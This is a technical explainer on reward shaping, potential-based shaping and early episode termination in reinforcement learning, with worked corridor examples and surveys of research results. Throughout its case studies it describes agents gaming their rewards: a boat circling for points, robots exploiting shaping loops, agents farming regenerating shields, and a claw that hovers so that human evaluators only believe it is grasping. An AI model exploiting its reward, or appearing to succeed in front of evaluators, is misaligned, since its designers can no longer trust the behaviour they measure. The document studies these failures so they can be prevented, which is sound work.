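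Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Before shaping, a step forward and a step back total −2. Adding 3 for every step in the right direction raises that total to 1. Without discounting or a time limit, repeating the round trip forever then gives more total reward than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step in the wrong direction fixes this by bringing the round trip back to −2. This is potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises by 3 per state toward the goal.

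Parr's slides attribute the circling to a different cause, a reward for balancing. This reward keeps adding up while the agent stays upright and may come to outweigh the reward for arriving, especially if turning toward the goal risks a fall. Such a reward could well produce circles, but Randløv and Alstrøm blamed a different one, and their own account is the better authority. The difference matters for the fix, because penalizing the agent for driving away from the goal would do nothing about a reward for staying upright. Randløv and Alstrøm also report that their agent eventually learned both to balance and to reach the goal.

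In the soccer case, which Ng and colleagues reported in 1999 alongside the bicycle case, the designer wanted a robot that scored goals and added a reward for getting the ball. The agent learned to "vibrate" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score. The account is secondhand, and Parr retells it without naming an experiment, so it comes without measurements.

The loop here is very short, since the robot only has to touch the ball, lose contact and touch it again. If a touch earned 1 and a goal 100, a robot that touched the ball on every second step would match the reward for a goal after 200 steps. Parr remarks that such rewards are hard to balance against each other. Cutting the reward for a touch to 0.1, for example, only raises the break-even point to 2,000 steps. With a potential for possession, the robot instead gains 1 when it gets the ball and loses 1 when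 it gives it up, so vibrating earns nothing. The robot also loses 1 when it shoots, but that only cancels the point for getting the ball, and it still receives the reward for scoring.

### Rewards that refill

In the bicycle and soccer cases, the agent created the reward loop through its own movements, but in other cases the environment makes the loop possible by restoring whatever the agent has used up.

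The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019, is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded agents for reducing enemy units' health or the energy shields that protect them. Units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. In a firsthand account that Dharna and colleagues collected, Samvelyan describes agents that could have destroyed these units but instead repeatedly let their shields recover and shot the shields down again.

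Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Destroying it before its shield recharges earns the agents 150 for damage, and each recharge they allow lets them earn up to 50 more. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit but don't say how. One sound fix would be to subtract every point the enemy regains from the agents' reward. The total damage reward from one enemy could then never exceed 150, however long the fight lasted.

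The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) looks like the same fault but differs in one important respect. Most people understand the aim of the game, CoastRunners, as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

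The trained boat found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, timing its laps to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored more than was possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

The points for targets came from the game and made up the entire task reward. There was no added reward to remove, and the fault lay in choosing that score as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which makes sense if the real task is to finish the race, but nobody had written that task down as a reward.

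The layout of the course also mattered. If the targets had stayed down after one hit, the boat could not have kept scoring by circling, and Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that it would have circled forever on a course without the lagoon. They conclude that a designer can't judge a reward function without also looking at the environment. OpenAI suggested three remedies: learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on the agent's behaviour, and training on many similar games so that the agent learns the usual aim of a race. It warned that the last remedy could also teach the agent something wrong. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat doing so as a minor mistake even where the stakes are higher.

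To win NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents manage this so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from, so designers commonly train on the game score, even though they know it is imperfect. The score counts kills, gold and descent into the dungeon. In a 2021 competition, according to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

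The evidence is less clear for camping than for the boat. OpenAI could say that circling outscored any normal race, but there is no such comparison for camping. Descending also earns points, though the deeper levels are more dangerous, so camping may have been the best these agents could manage rather than the highest-scoring strategy. Camping is also harder to fix, because the obvious solution, rewarding only victory, brings back the original difficulty.

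One way to break a loop is to reward each achievement only once. In the corridor, if the agent earns +1 the first time it enters each cell to the right of the start, these rewards can total at most 7. This works only if the program can detect what is new. In 2024, Peter Whidden described an agent for the video game Pokémon Red that at first earned a reward whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The agent soon left the starting room but got stuck in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing screens that counted as new and earned more rewards. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map (recounted by Dharna and colleagues from Whidden's description).

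### When a measurement stands in for the achievement

A shaping reward can also fail without creating a loop. In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up a red Lego block and stack it on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. Irpan's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) presents this as one of several failures before the system eventually worked.

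The measurement was easy to satisfy without stacking the blocks. If both are equally tall, turning the red one upside down on the table raises its bottom face by one block height, the same as stacking it would. Changing the size of the reward would not help, because the measured height is the same either way.

To fix this, the designer has to change what the reward measures. Krakovna and colleagues list two further conditions: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Irpan describes two broader options. The designer can reward only the finished stack, which often leaves the robot with too little to learn from, or keep adding terms and adjusting their weights until the right behaviour appears. The published reward for the Lego task has so many terms and weights that Irpan guesses it took a lot of time to design.

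Adding reward terms can create new ways to exploit the reward. Irpan retells a story from a research talk about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail had gone in, and the robot punched it in with its limbs. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer. The robot then picked it up and threw it at the nail. In another story, a robot arm had to reach a point whose position was defined relative to a table. It slammed the table so hard that the table fell over and brought the point to the arm. Irpan says that these accounts are secondhand and reports not having seen videos of any of the behaviours. The stories illustrate the fault but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

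A better documented case is a simulated claw that learned from people's judgments. Evaluators watched short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. They saw the scene from a single angle, so the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

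The same fault occurs outside reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit as an oscillator, a device that produces a steady wave. The score rewarded a frequency of 25 kHz and a steady rhythm. It also rewarded any measurable output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which were stable enough over the 2-millisecond test to pass for oscillation. The search had kept amplifiers because they earned the intermediate reward for producing any output.

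### What potential-based shaping would have prevented

Ng and colleagues traced "some well-known 'bugs'" to shaping rewards that are not potential-based, but they did not claim that potential-based shaping would have prevented all these failures. The table applies their theorem to the main cases, assuming that the designer gives final states a potential of zero.

| Case | What earned the reward | Would a potential-based version make the intended behaviour best? |
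|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | driving toward the goal | Yes, if arriving is the task reward |
| Soccer robot | touching the ball | Yes, if scoring is the task reward |
| StarCraft | damage, including damage to regrown shields | Yes, if winning is the task reward |
| Lego block | height of the bottom face | Yes, if stacking is the task reward, though early training may still favour the flip |
| CoastRunners | the game's score | No, because the score was the task reward |
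| NetHack | the game's score | No, for the same reason |

The "no" answers follow from the theorem, because shaping with a potential preserves the best policy under the task reward even when that policy is a bad one. Suppose the corridor belongs to a game that gives 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 point for a coin in cell 4, which reappears as soon as the agent leaves. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal and uses the game's points as the task reward. Pacing between cells 3 and 4 earns 50, and walking straight to the goal earns 11. Shaping with the cell number as the potential lowers both returns by 3, to 47 and 8, so pacing is still better by 39. For the same reason, using even a careful measure of progress around the CoastRunners course as the potential would have left the boat in the lagoon.

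Removing shaping doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft challenge, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without reward shaping. The agents learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought quite well. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought the agents themselves were learning to fight. The reward was reasonable, but the environment had a gap, which the designers closed by changing what happened at the boundary.

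To repair a wrong task reward, the designer has to state the real goal. For the boat race, Irpan suggests a reward of +1 for finishing within a given time and 0 otherwise. The designer could then add the game's points back as a shaping potential, but this would add the same total to every race from the same start, so no unfinished race would end with a higher return than any other. The boat would still have to finish occasionally before it could learn from the finishing reward. The plain score is attractive because it rewarded the boat from the first target onward, but this also led the boat to pursue points instead of finishing.

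Many engineers accept that risk. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, an experimental study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping rewards that lack the theorem's guarantee. Some direct rewards pass the loop test anyway. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, whose reward is its velocity. If running backward counts as negative velocity, the total reward for an episode is proportional to the distance between start and finish. Running forward and back again earns nothing, as it would with a potential equal to the robot's position.

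## When shaping speeds up learning and when it slows it

Shaping rewards can speed up training in three ways. They can give feedback soon after an action instead of at the end of the episode. They can steer exploration so the agent visits promising states more often and finds the goal sooner. They can also make the policy gradient less noisy, so each update needs fewer episodes. A direct reward, such as +1 for each step toward the goal, can do all three but may change which policy is best. The effects of a potential-based reward depend on how the learner scores its actions, and for one common kind of policy gradient it affects only the noise.

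### Shaping as a baseline

Suppose the learner scores each action by the full return that follows it. Potential-based rewards cancel from any step onward, just as they do from the start of an episode. If the potential is zero wherever the episode stops, the shaped return from step t is

G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The subtracted term depends on the state in which the agent acted but not on the action it chose, so it is a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) derived this result in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved it again in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* and added that shaping can make the gradient noisier.

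The corridor shows both effects. The coin-flip agent's return from cell 3 is either 10 or 0. With the cell number as the potential, the return becomes 7 or −3, the same values as with the earlier baseline of 3, and the average squared return falls from 30 to 21. With the misleading potential −n, the return becomes 13 or 3, and the average squared return rises to 57. If a learner already fits its own baseline, both the benefit and the harm soon disappear because the baseline adjusts to the shaped returns.

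This result matters most when the goal is hard to reach. The agent that moves right with probability 0.1 almost never gets to cell 10. With the cell number as the potential, it receives a shaping reward on every step, but in every failed episode these rewards add up to −3 whether its first step was left or right, so they give no information about which was better. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot help a full-return policy gradient when the agent never reaches the reward.

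A direct reward of +1 per step to the right can give the agent a learning signal from failed episodes, because its total differs from one failed episode to the next. A potential that the designer leaves in place at the time limit can do the same, since an episode that runs out of time in cell 6 then has a higher return than one that runs out in cell 2. In both cases the signal comes from the part of the reward that doesn't cancel, and that part can also change the best policy.

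### What changes when the learner bootstraps

A learner that bootstraps scores each step as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is its own value estimate. A potential can have more effect early in training, when those estimates are wrong. The table shows the scores for the agent that never reaches the goal, again with the cell number as the potential and no discounting.

| How the learner scores the action | Step right from cell 3 | Step left from cell 3 |
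|---|---|---|
| Full return, no baseline | −3 | −3 |
| Full return, fitted baseline | 0 | 0 |
| One step, all value estimates still 0 | +1 | −1 |
| One step, value estimates fully adjusted | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, shaping temporarily pushes the policy toward the goal before any episode has reached it. Every failed episode from cell *n* has a shaping total of −*n*, so the value estimates fall toward −*n* and the scores return to zero. The agent has to find the goal before this happens. Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting value estimates describes the same effect.

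Many policy-gradient systems use a method between full returns and one-step scores, called *generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman and colleagues analysed in the same paper. If δₜ is the one-step score at step t, the method scores the action by

δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step score remains, and at λ = 1 the sum equals the full return minus the value estimate.

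Each δ has the form of a reward shaped with V as the potential, so Schulman and colleagues describe their method as shaping with the learned value function, followed by a steeper discount. When V is accurate, this shaping moves the whole expected effect of an action into its immediate reward. For the coin-flip agent, a step right from cell 3 gives δ = +1, and the later δs average zero. Those later δs add only noise, so a λ below 1 can safely shrink them. When V is inaccurate, the later δs also contain real consequences of the action, and shrinking them biases the gradient.

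In the experiments, intermediate values of λ worked best. On a pole-balancing task, averaged over 21 runs, the policy improved fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a simulated two-legged walker, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99.

We can now work out what a designer's own potential adds under this method. While the value estimates are still zero, it adds

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …]

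to the score of the action at step t. The term −Φ(sₜ) is a baseline. The rest favours actions that soon lead to states of high potential, and it vanishes at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95 with γ close to 1, the next state has a weight of only about 5 percent, and most of the weight falls on the next 20 or so states. The potential still steers the agent, but through an average over those states, so it says less about any single action.

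### How soon the feedback becomes reliable

In the thesis *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) proposed the *reward horizon* as a measure of how much earlier shaping provides useful feedback. It is the number of steps a learner has to look ahead to see enough rewards to pick a nearly optimal action. In the unshaped corridor, it is seven steps from cell 3, because every reward before the goal is 0. With the cell number as the potential, it is one step, because a step right immediately earns more than a step left. Laud proved that, for a learning algorithm built to use the reward horizon, learning time depends mainly on the number of states within that horizon rather than on the total number of states.

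Laud then tested ordinary Q-learning on a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, each step gave a reward of −1, and one action in five moved the agent in a random direction. Laud divided the grid into bands and gave all the cells in a band the same potential, except those on its edge. Crossing a band took at least H steps, so the reward horizon could not be shorter than H. Over 100 runs per setting, training time generally rose as H increased from 1 to 198. The trend did not hold around H = 100, which Laud attributes to the grid's boundaries. At H = 198, the length of the shortest path, the shaped learner did about as well as one without shaping.

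In another experiment on the same grid, the potential was the true value of each state. After two million actions, the shaped learners were within a few hundred steps of the best possible path length. The unshaped learner needed about nineteen million actions before its policy reached the goal in under 5,000 steps. These gains are close to an upper limit, because a designer who knew the true values would not need to train an agent. Laud also gave the true values only to cells on every fourth, seventh or tenth diagonal. All three versions learned faster than the unshaped learner, but the benefit shrank as the diagonals got further apart.

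The reward horizon matters for learners that rely more on early rewards than on late ones. Q-learning relies more on early rewards at the start of training, because information about distant rewards has to pass back through its estimates one state at a time. A policy gradient that uses full returns adds up every reward to the end of the episode, so a shorter horizon gives it no new information.

A good hint can also reduce how much the agent has to explore, and Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) calculated by how much in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. Their algorithm builds on a standard method that gives a bonus for rarely tried actions. The designer supplies a rough estimate of each state's best achievable value and a factor β large enough that β times the estimate is never below the true value. The algorithm scales its bonuses by the estimate and caps its own value estimates at β times the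 designer's. Once the cap rules out an action as the best one, the algorithm stops taking it and no longer visits states reachable only through it.

They proved a limit on the total reward lost during learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. The main term of this limit grows with the square root of the number of states the hint fails to rule out, instead of the number of all states. Consistent with this, in their simulations an agent that started in the middle of a maze with the goal to the left could use the hint to ignore the right half, and it learned much faster. In a single corridor with nothing to rule out, the gain was small. Moderate errors in the hint made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially in mazes with few routes to the goal.

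This is the clearest proof that prior knowledge can reduce exploration, but it doesn't show that adding a shaping reward to PPO does the same. The algorithm never adds the hint to the reward. It also needs a list of all states and a count of every visit, and it is designed to explore systematically, unlike a policy gradient method.

### How a sound potential can still slow learning

A learner can fail even with what looks like the ideal potential, the best achievable value of each state. Parr points out that with this potential, a planner that knows the environment and starts its estimates at zero finishes in a single pass. Müller and Kudenko used it to train Q-learning agents to cross a 25 × 25 grid, varying only the starting estimates. Agents that started at zero, or within a hundredth of it, converged within 100,000 steps, but those that started at +1 or −1 did not.

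This happens because of the first update to each estimate. On an ordinary step with no task reward, an action's estimate rises only if its shaping reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. With this potential, the best action gets a shaping reward of exactly 0 and every other action gets less. If γ = 0.95 and all estimates start at +1, the threshold is 0.05, so even the best action's estimate falls and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. If they start at −1, the threshold is −0.05. Forty steps from the goal, a step in the wrong direction gets about −0.013, so its estimate rises and the agent repeats the mistake.

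To fix this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant everywhere except in final states. If ordinary steps have no task reward, the right shift is the negative of the starting estimate. They tested this on a grid with a potential based on distance to the goal and starting estimates of −1, 0 and +1. In each case, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

The shift can also cancel a step cost, but this causes a problem when the episode ends. With a cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of zero, the shift lowers the potential by 20. Final states keep a potential of zero, so the agent earns an extra 20 for stepping into any of them, including whatever state it is in when time runs out. Some of the five runs learned quickly, but others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

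The idea partly carried over to neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. Müller and Kudenko used speed as the potential and trained ten networks for each of several shifts. The networks solved the task reliably only with no shift or with the shift that cancels the −1 reward, and the canceling shift gave the best policies. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of +1 per step, shifts that added a further positive reward to each step kept performance near zero. All these learners estimate the value of actions. A policy gradient method is less vulnerable to the problem, because a constant error in its value function changes the scores of all actions in a state equally, except where an action ends the episode.

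#### Rewards with the wrong sign

With γ below 1, a step in the right direction can earn a negative shaping reward. If the potential is positive, an increase of δ earns a positive reward only when

δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and the potential n + 10, a step right from cell 3 earns 0.9 × 14 − 13 = −0.4, and a step left earns −2.2. The step right is still better, but a learner whose estimates start at zero will lower its estimate of that step after trying it. The potential n − 20 causes the opposite error by rewarding a step left from cell 3 with +0.8. Both potentials are harmless in the long run. The problem is greatest for robots whose controllers act many times a second, because each step then changes the potential very little. Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially with progress, so that equal steps forward produce larger increases where the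 potential is already high.

A related mistake explains a result from Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for choosing the same actions as a policy known to balance a pole well. The agent scored about 499 out of 500 when they added the bonus directly, but only 9 when they turned it into a difference, as if it were a potential. When the bonus instead favoured a policy known to be bad, the agent scored 9 with the direct bonus and 500 with the difference.

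A potential that depends on the action is safe only if the learner adds it back when choosing an action. The learner used by Gupta, Chandak and colleagues did not, so every recommended action lost exactly the amount the designer meant to add. They present the result as a weakness of potential-based shaping, but their learner did not meet the theorem's conditions. Their proof that shaping leaves the average gradient unchanged is the stronger criticism.

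#### Potentials that are too large or misleading

The potential next to the goal should be smaller than the reward for reaching it. If the corridor's potential is 2n, the step into the goal earns 10 − 18 = −8, and an agent that bootstraps from estimates of zero will at first learn to avoid that step. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* guards against this by capping its learned potential at 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so the last step always earns at least 0.1.

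Learned potentials can also penalize the early steps of a correct solution. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a model to predict rewards from camera images and tested it on a door-closing task that was not in its training data. The predicted reward fell as an expert policy moved the robot arm into position, and it peaked only when the door closed. A learner using these predictions as a potential would lose reward during the first part of the correct movement. It could still learn the task, but only after its value estimates had compensated for the error.

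### Results from simulated robots

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed. The basic reward covered speed and turning, with penalties for jerky movement, high forces and falls. Three shaping terms rewarded an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. Ten training runs used direct shaping, which added these terms to the reward at every step, ten used potential-based shaping, which added only the changes in them, and ten used no shaping. Each run used PPO with 4,096 simulated robots and 1,000 policy updates.

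| | Basic reward only | Direct shaping | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between runs at the end | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Average body height | not given | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

Measured by the basic reward, training with potential-based shaping was slightly faster and reached a slightly higher final score. In theory, we should expect only a small gain, because the basic reward already gave feedback at every step and λ was 0.95, which leaves a potential little influence over single actions.

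The more useful difference was that the potential-based versions were far less sensitive to the weight of each term, which Jeon and colleagues varied from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With a large direct reward for staying upright, the robot ran worse because it held its body still, although a running body naturally sways. The heights in the table show the same effect on a smaller scale, with direct shaping holding the robot near the designer's guess of 0.60 metres while the other robots settled on a taller posture.

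Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because including it made training unstable, but the learner still discounted at 0.99. Their potential-based shaping therefore differed slightly from the version in the theorem, in effect adding a direct reward equal to 1 percent of the potential. This may partly explain why it also corrected the inward-turned legs that appeared under the basic reward, although a temporary influence early in training could have done the same.

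Shaping makes a larger difference when the task reward is sparse. *Rewarding DINO* also trained robot arms with PPO on eight tasks used to train the reward model, using a reward for success alone, a hand-written dense reward, or the success reward plus the learned potential. The success reward alone was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window, but most needed one of the denser rewards. No version solved the assembly task. Shaping mattered less in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Without feedback on each turn, the agent learned more slowly but reached the same final performance over five runs.

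Learned value functions can also serve as potentials when rewards are already frequent. *SLOPE* (2026) used one to shape the rewards of an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. On eight simulated control tasks with dense rewards, the agent learned faster and reached higher final performance than the comparison methods. A shorter reward horizon helps a planner that looks only a few steps ahead in a way that it does not help a policy gradient method that uses full returns.

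The quality of the potential still matters. *MAPL* (2026) trained walking robots on four tasks with several kinds of reward, each with and without a potential-difference term. The term helped with the paper's own reward, which combines preferences about several aspects of walking. With rewards written by a language model, or learned from preferences on a single criterion, it often made training unstable or made it plateau early. *MAPL* attributes this to poorly structured rewards. Under the theorem, such potentials would not change the best policy, so the harm must come from the learning process or from an implementation that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

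Even with accurate intermediate rewards, training can penalize correct actions for later failures. In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks made up of several subtasks. If an arm completes two subtasks and fails the third, generalized advantage estimation assigns some of the blame to the earlier, correct actions. The researchers argue that dense shaping rewards provide useful guidance but can't correct this. They left the one-step scores unchanged but reduced how much of a failed subtask's scores reached the subtasks before it. Together with extra practice on the hardest subtasks, this raised the success rate on ten long tasks from 95.4 to 99.0 percent with one robot model and from 94.8 to 98.8 percent with another.

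## Ending episodes early to speed up learning

Early termination speeds up training mainly by changing what data is collected. A simulated robot that falls one second into a 20-second episode spends the other 19 seconds on the ground, so most of the data from that episode shows it lying down. If the episode ends at the fall, the robot can start another attempt at once.

In the corridor, the pit in cell 0 normally ends the episode. In a variant, the pit instead traps the agent, which stays there with reward 0 until step 100. The coin-flip agent still reaches the goal in about 30 percent of its episodes, but its episodes take much longer.

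| | Pit ends the episode | Pit traps the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode length | 21 steps | 79 steps |
| Share of steps spent in the pit | none | 73 percent |
| Goals reached per 100,000 steps | about 1,430 | about 380 |

Ending the episode when the agent reaches the pit gives the learner almost four times as many successes from the same amount of data. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, because a trapped agent can't earn any more reward.

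Ending the episode at a failure removes any reward the agent could have earned afterwards. Suppose the agent earns 0.05 for each step it spends in the trap. Walking to the goal is still best, since it earns 10, while walking straight into the trap earns 97 × 0.05, or 4.85. But an agent that moves right with probability 0.3 reaches the goal only once in 400 episodes. In nearly all the others, it falls into the trap after seven or eight steps and earns about 4.6. The sooner it falls in, the more it earns, so policy-gradient training makes it walk left. It ends up in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a much better one exists. If falling in ends the episode, the agent earns nothing in the trap and this local optimum disappears. However, experiments with a simulated pendulum have shown that termination can also create local optima.

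### Flips, kicks and miming on the ground

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) measured how early termination affects learning on a difficult task. The paper used PPO to train simulated characters to copy recorded human motions, rewarding them at every step for matching the recording. An episode ended when the torso, head or certain other body parts touched the ground, and the character got no reward for the remaining time.

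To test this rule, they trained characters on four motions without it, so every episode ran for the full 20 seconds. They also tested a second technique, which starts each episode at a random moment of the recorded motion instead of always at the same one. The scores below are fractions of the highest possible return. In the tests, every character started from a fixed state and no episode ended early.

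| Motion | Random starts only | Early termination only | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Spinkick | 0.358 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| Sideflip | 0.355 | 0.717 | 0.823 |
| Backflip | 0.379 | 0.730 | 0.791 |

Without early termination, the scores for the three acrobatic motions fell by more than half, while the score for walking hardly changed. Some characters fell over and mimed the motion while lying on the ground. Joint angles and joint speeds made up 75 percent of the reward, and a character can match much of both while lying down, which helps explain how this behavior could earn reward.

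Peng and colleagues note that most of these figures come from a single training run, because each policy took so long to train, but that the behaviours were consistent across several runs. The drops for the acrobatic motions are large enough to take seriously, but a difference like that between 0.848 and 0.858 is too small. The scores can also be misleading. Without random starts, the backflip still scored 0.730, but the character only made a small hop backward and never turned over in the air. The experiment also doesn't separate the two effects of termination, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better data and how much from removing the reward for miming.

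In *DiffMimic*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that training on the backflip did not converge with random starts alone, and that adding early termination did not fix this. They trained a similar character but used a simulator whose equations they could differentiate. Their method calculates directly how each action changes the later differences from the recording, instead of estimating a policy gradient from returns.

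Termination therefore neither caused the failure nor fixed it. Ren and colleagues do not explain why it didn't help. One possible reason is that their calculation covers only the steps that took place. Differentiating the simulator's equations misses the reward a character loses when an episode ends, because that loss is a sudden jump. A policy gradient based on returns includes the loss, so the earlier result may not carry over to other kinds of learner.

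When the character strays too far from the recording, their own method instead puts it back into the recorded pose and continues the episode. Like termination, this avoids wasting time on hopeless states, but it also lets the character practise the rest of the motion. Combined with random starts, the method needed 3.8 million samples to learn to repeat the backflip for 20 seconds, compared with 31.2 million for the method of Peng and colleagues.

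### Termination rules as part of the specification

A designer can end an episode when the agent falls, or at any other sign that the episode is going wrong. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019) describes a method that ends an episode when the agent leaves the states an expert tends to visit. Learning needed far less data, including with a policy-gradient method, and the method still worked well when the expert was not very good. However, the agent can't discover a better strategy that requires leaving those states.

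Designers of humanoid robots now write such rules as numerical limits. The robot in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, learns to follow reference motions, most of them reconstructed from videos. An episode ends under any of three conditions:

- The pelvis is more than 25 cm from its reference position.
- The height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist is off by more than 25 cm.
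- The direction of gravity, measured relative to the robot's body, differs from the reference by more than 0.8, which corresponds to about 47 degrees.

Besides saving time, these limits can enforce requirements that the reward leaves out. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues switched off the rewards for the robot's absolute position and orientation. The reward still covers speed and posture, but only the termination rule directly requires the robot to be in the right place. Other systems also use termination to protect the hardware. *HuMBLE* (2026) ends an episode if the robot hits the ground too hard or collides with itself.

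In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026) used termination to rule out unwanted solutions one by one. They trained a simulated humanoid to push itself along on a four-wheeled roller board, with no recorded skateboarding to copy. Each episode starts with one foot on the board and the other on the floor, and it ends if the foot on the board moves more than 5 cm from where it started. It also ends if the robot puts both feet on the board, crouches too low, twists more than 23 degrees relative to the board or gets more than 70 cm from the board.

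Early in training, most episodes ended because the foot moved or the body twisted. As the robot's stance improved, these failures became rarer and more episodes ended because the board had travelled too far. Soenessardien and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. The rules for ending an episode never change, but the robot has to learn to keep its foot in place before it can learn to travel. Over three runs, the trained robots held the intended stance 97.6 percent of the time and moved the board at an average of 0.27 metres per second. The researchers did not remove the rules one at a time, so they can't show which ones were necessary. All three runs began with a policy that could already walk.

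Ending the episode once the board had travelled 1.4 metres may have worked against the task, because the robot also earned reward at every step for staying upright in the right stance. A slower robot could collect those rewards for longer before it reached the limit. The slowest of the three runs had the longest episodes and the highest total reward, but this is only weak evidence, since the run with the middle speed had the shortest episodes.

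### How strict the rule should be

A rule that ends episodes too readily can slow learning down. Suppose that in the original corridor, any step to the left ends the episode. The best policy stays the same, and the coin-flip agent's average episode shrinks from 21 steps to 2. However, the agent reaches the goal in only one of every 128 episodes, or about 390 times per 100,000 steps instead of 1,430.

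*KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a humanoid robot that learns martial-arts moves from videos. The videos show how the body moves but not the forces required, and some of the reconstructed poses are physically impossible for the robot. With strict limits from the start, attempts at a 360-degree side flip ended too early for the robot to explore, and the reward stayed at 7.8. With a three-stage schedule, the reward reached 54.6.

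The schedule is a *termination curriculum*, which changes the limits during training. The limit on joint-angle error started at 90 degrees, dropped to 22.5 and then rose to 30. It is looser in the last stage because that stage adds stronger random pushes and larger variations in gravity and friction, and the robot needs room to recover. The comparison covers only one motion. The stages also differed in their rewards and disturbances, so the limits may not explain all of the improvement.

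Other designers only tighten the termination limits during training. *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026) divides each limit by a factor that rises from 0.7 to 1, so a final limit of 7 cm would start at 10 cm. In *PGMT* (2026), which trains humanoids on uneven ground, the difficulty of the terrain also determines how long the simulator waits before some of the termination rules take effect.

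A designer can also make each violation cost the robot only part of its future reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, did this for a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on things like motor torque, joint speed and the force on each foot. The name stands for "constraints as terminations". A violation doesn't restart the simulation, but the learner counts the reward from then on as if the episode had ended with probability δ:

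δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(cᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit *i*, mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows. If pᵢ is 0.25 and the violation is half as large as mᵢ, then δ is 0.125 and the robot loses an eighth of its future reward. A smaller violation removes less reward, so the robot keeps more of it as it moves back toward the limit. For limits the robot must never break, such as those on collisions, pᵢ is 1. For the rest, pᵢ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

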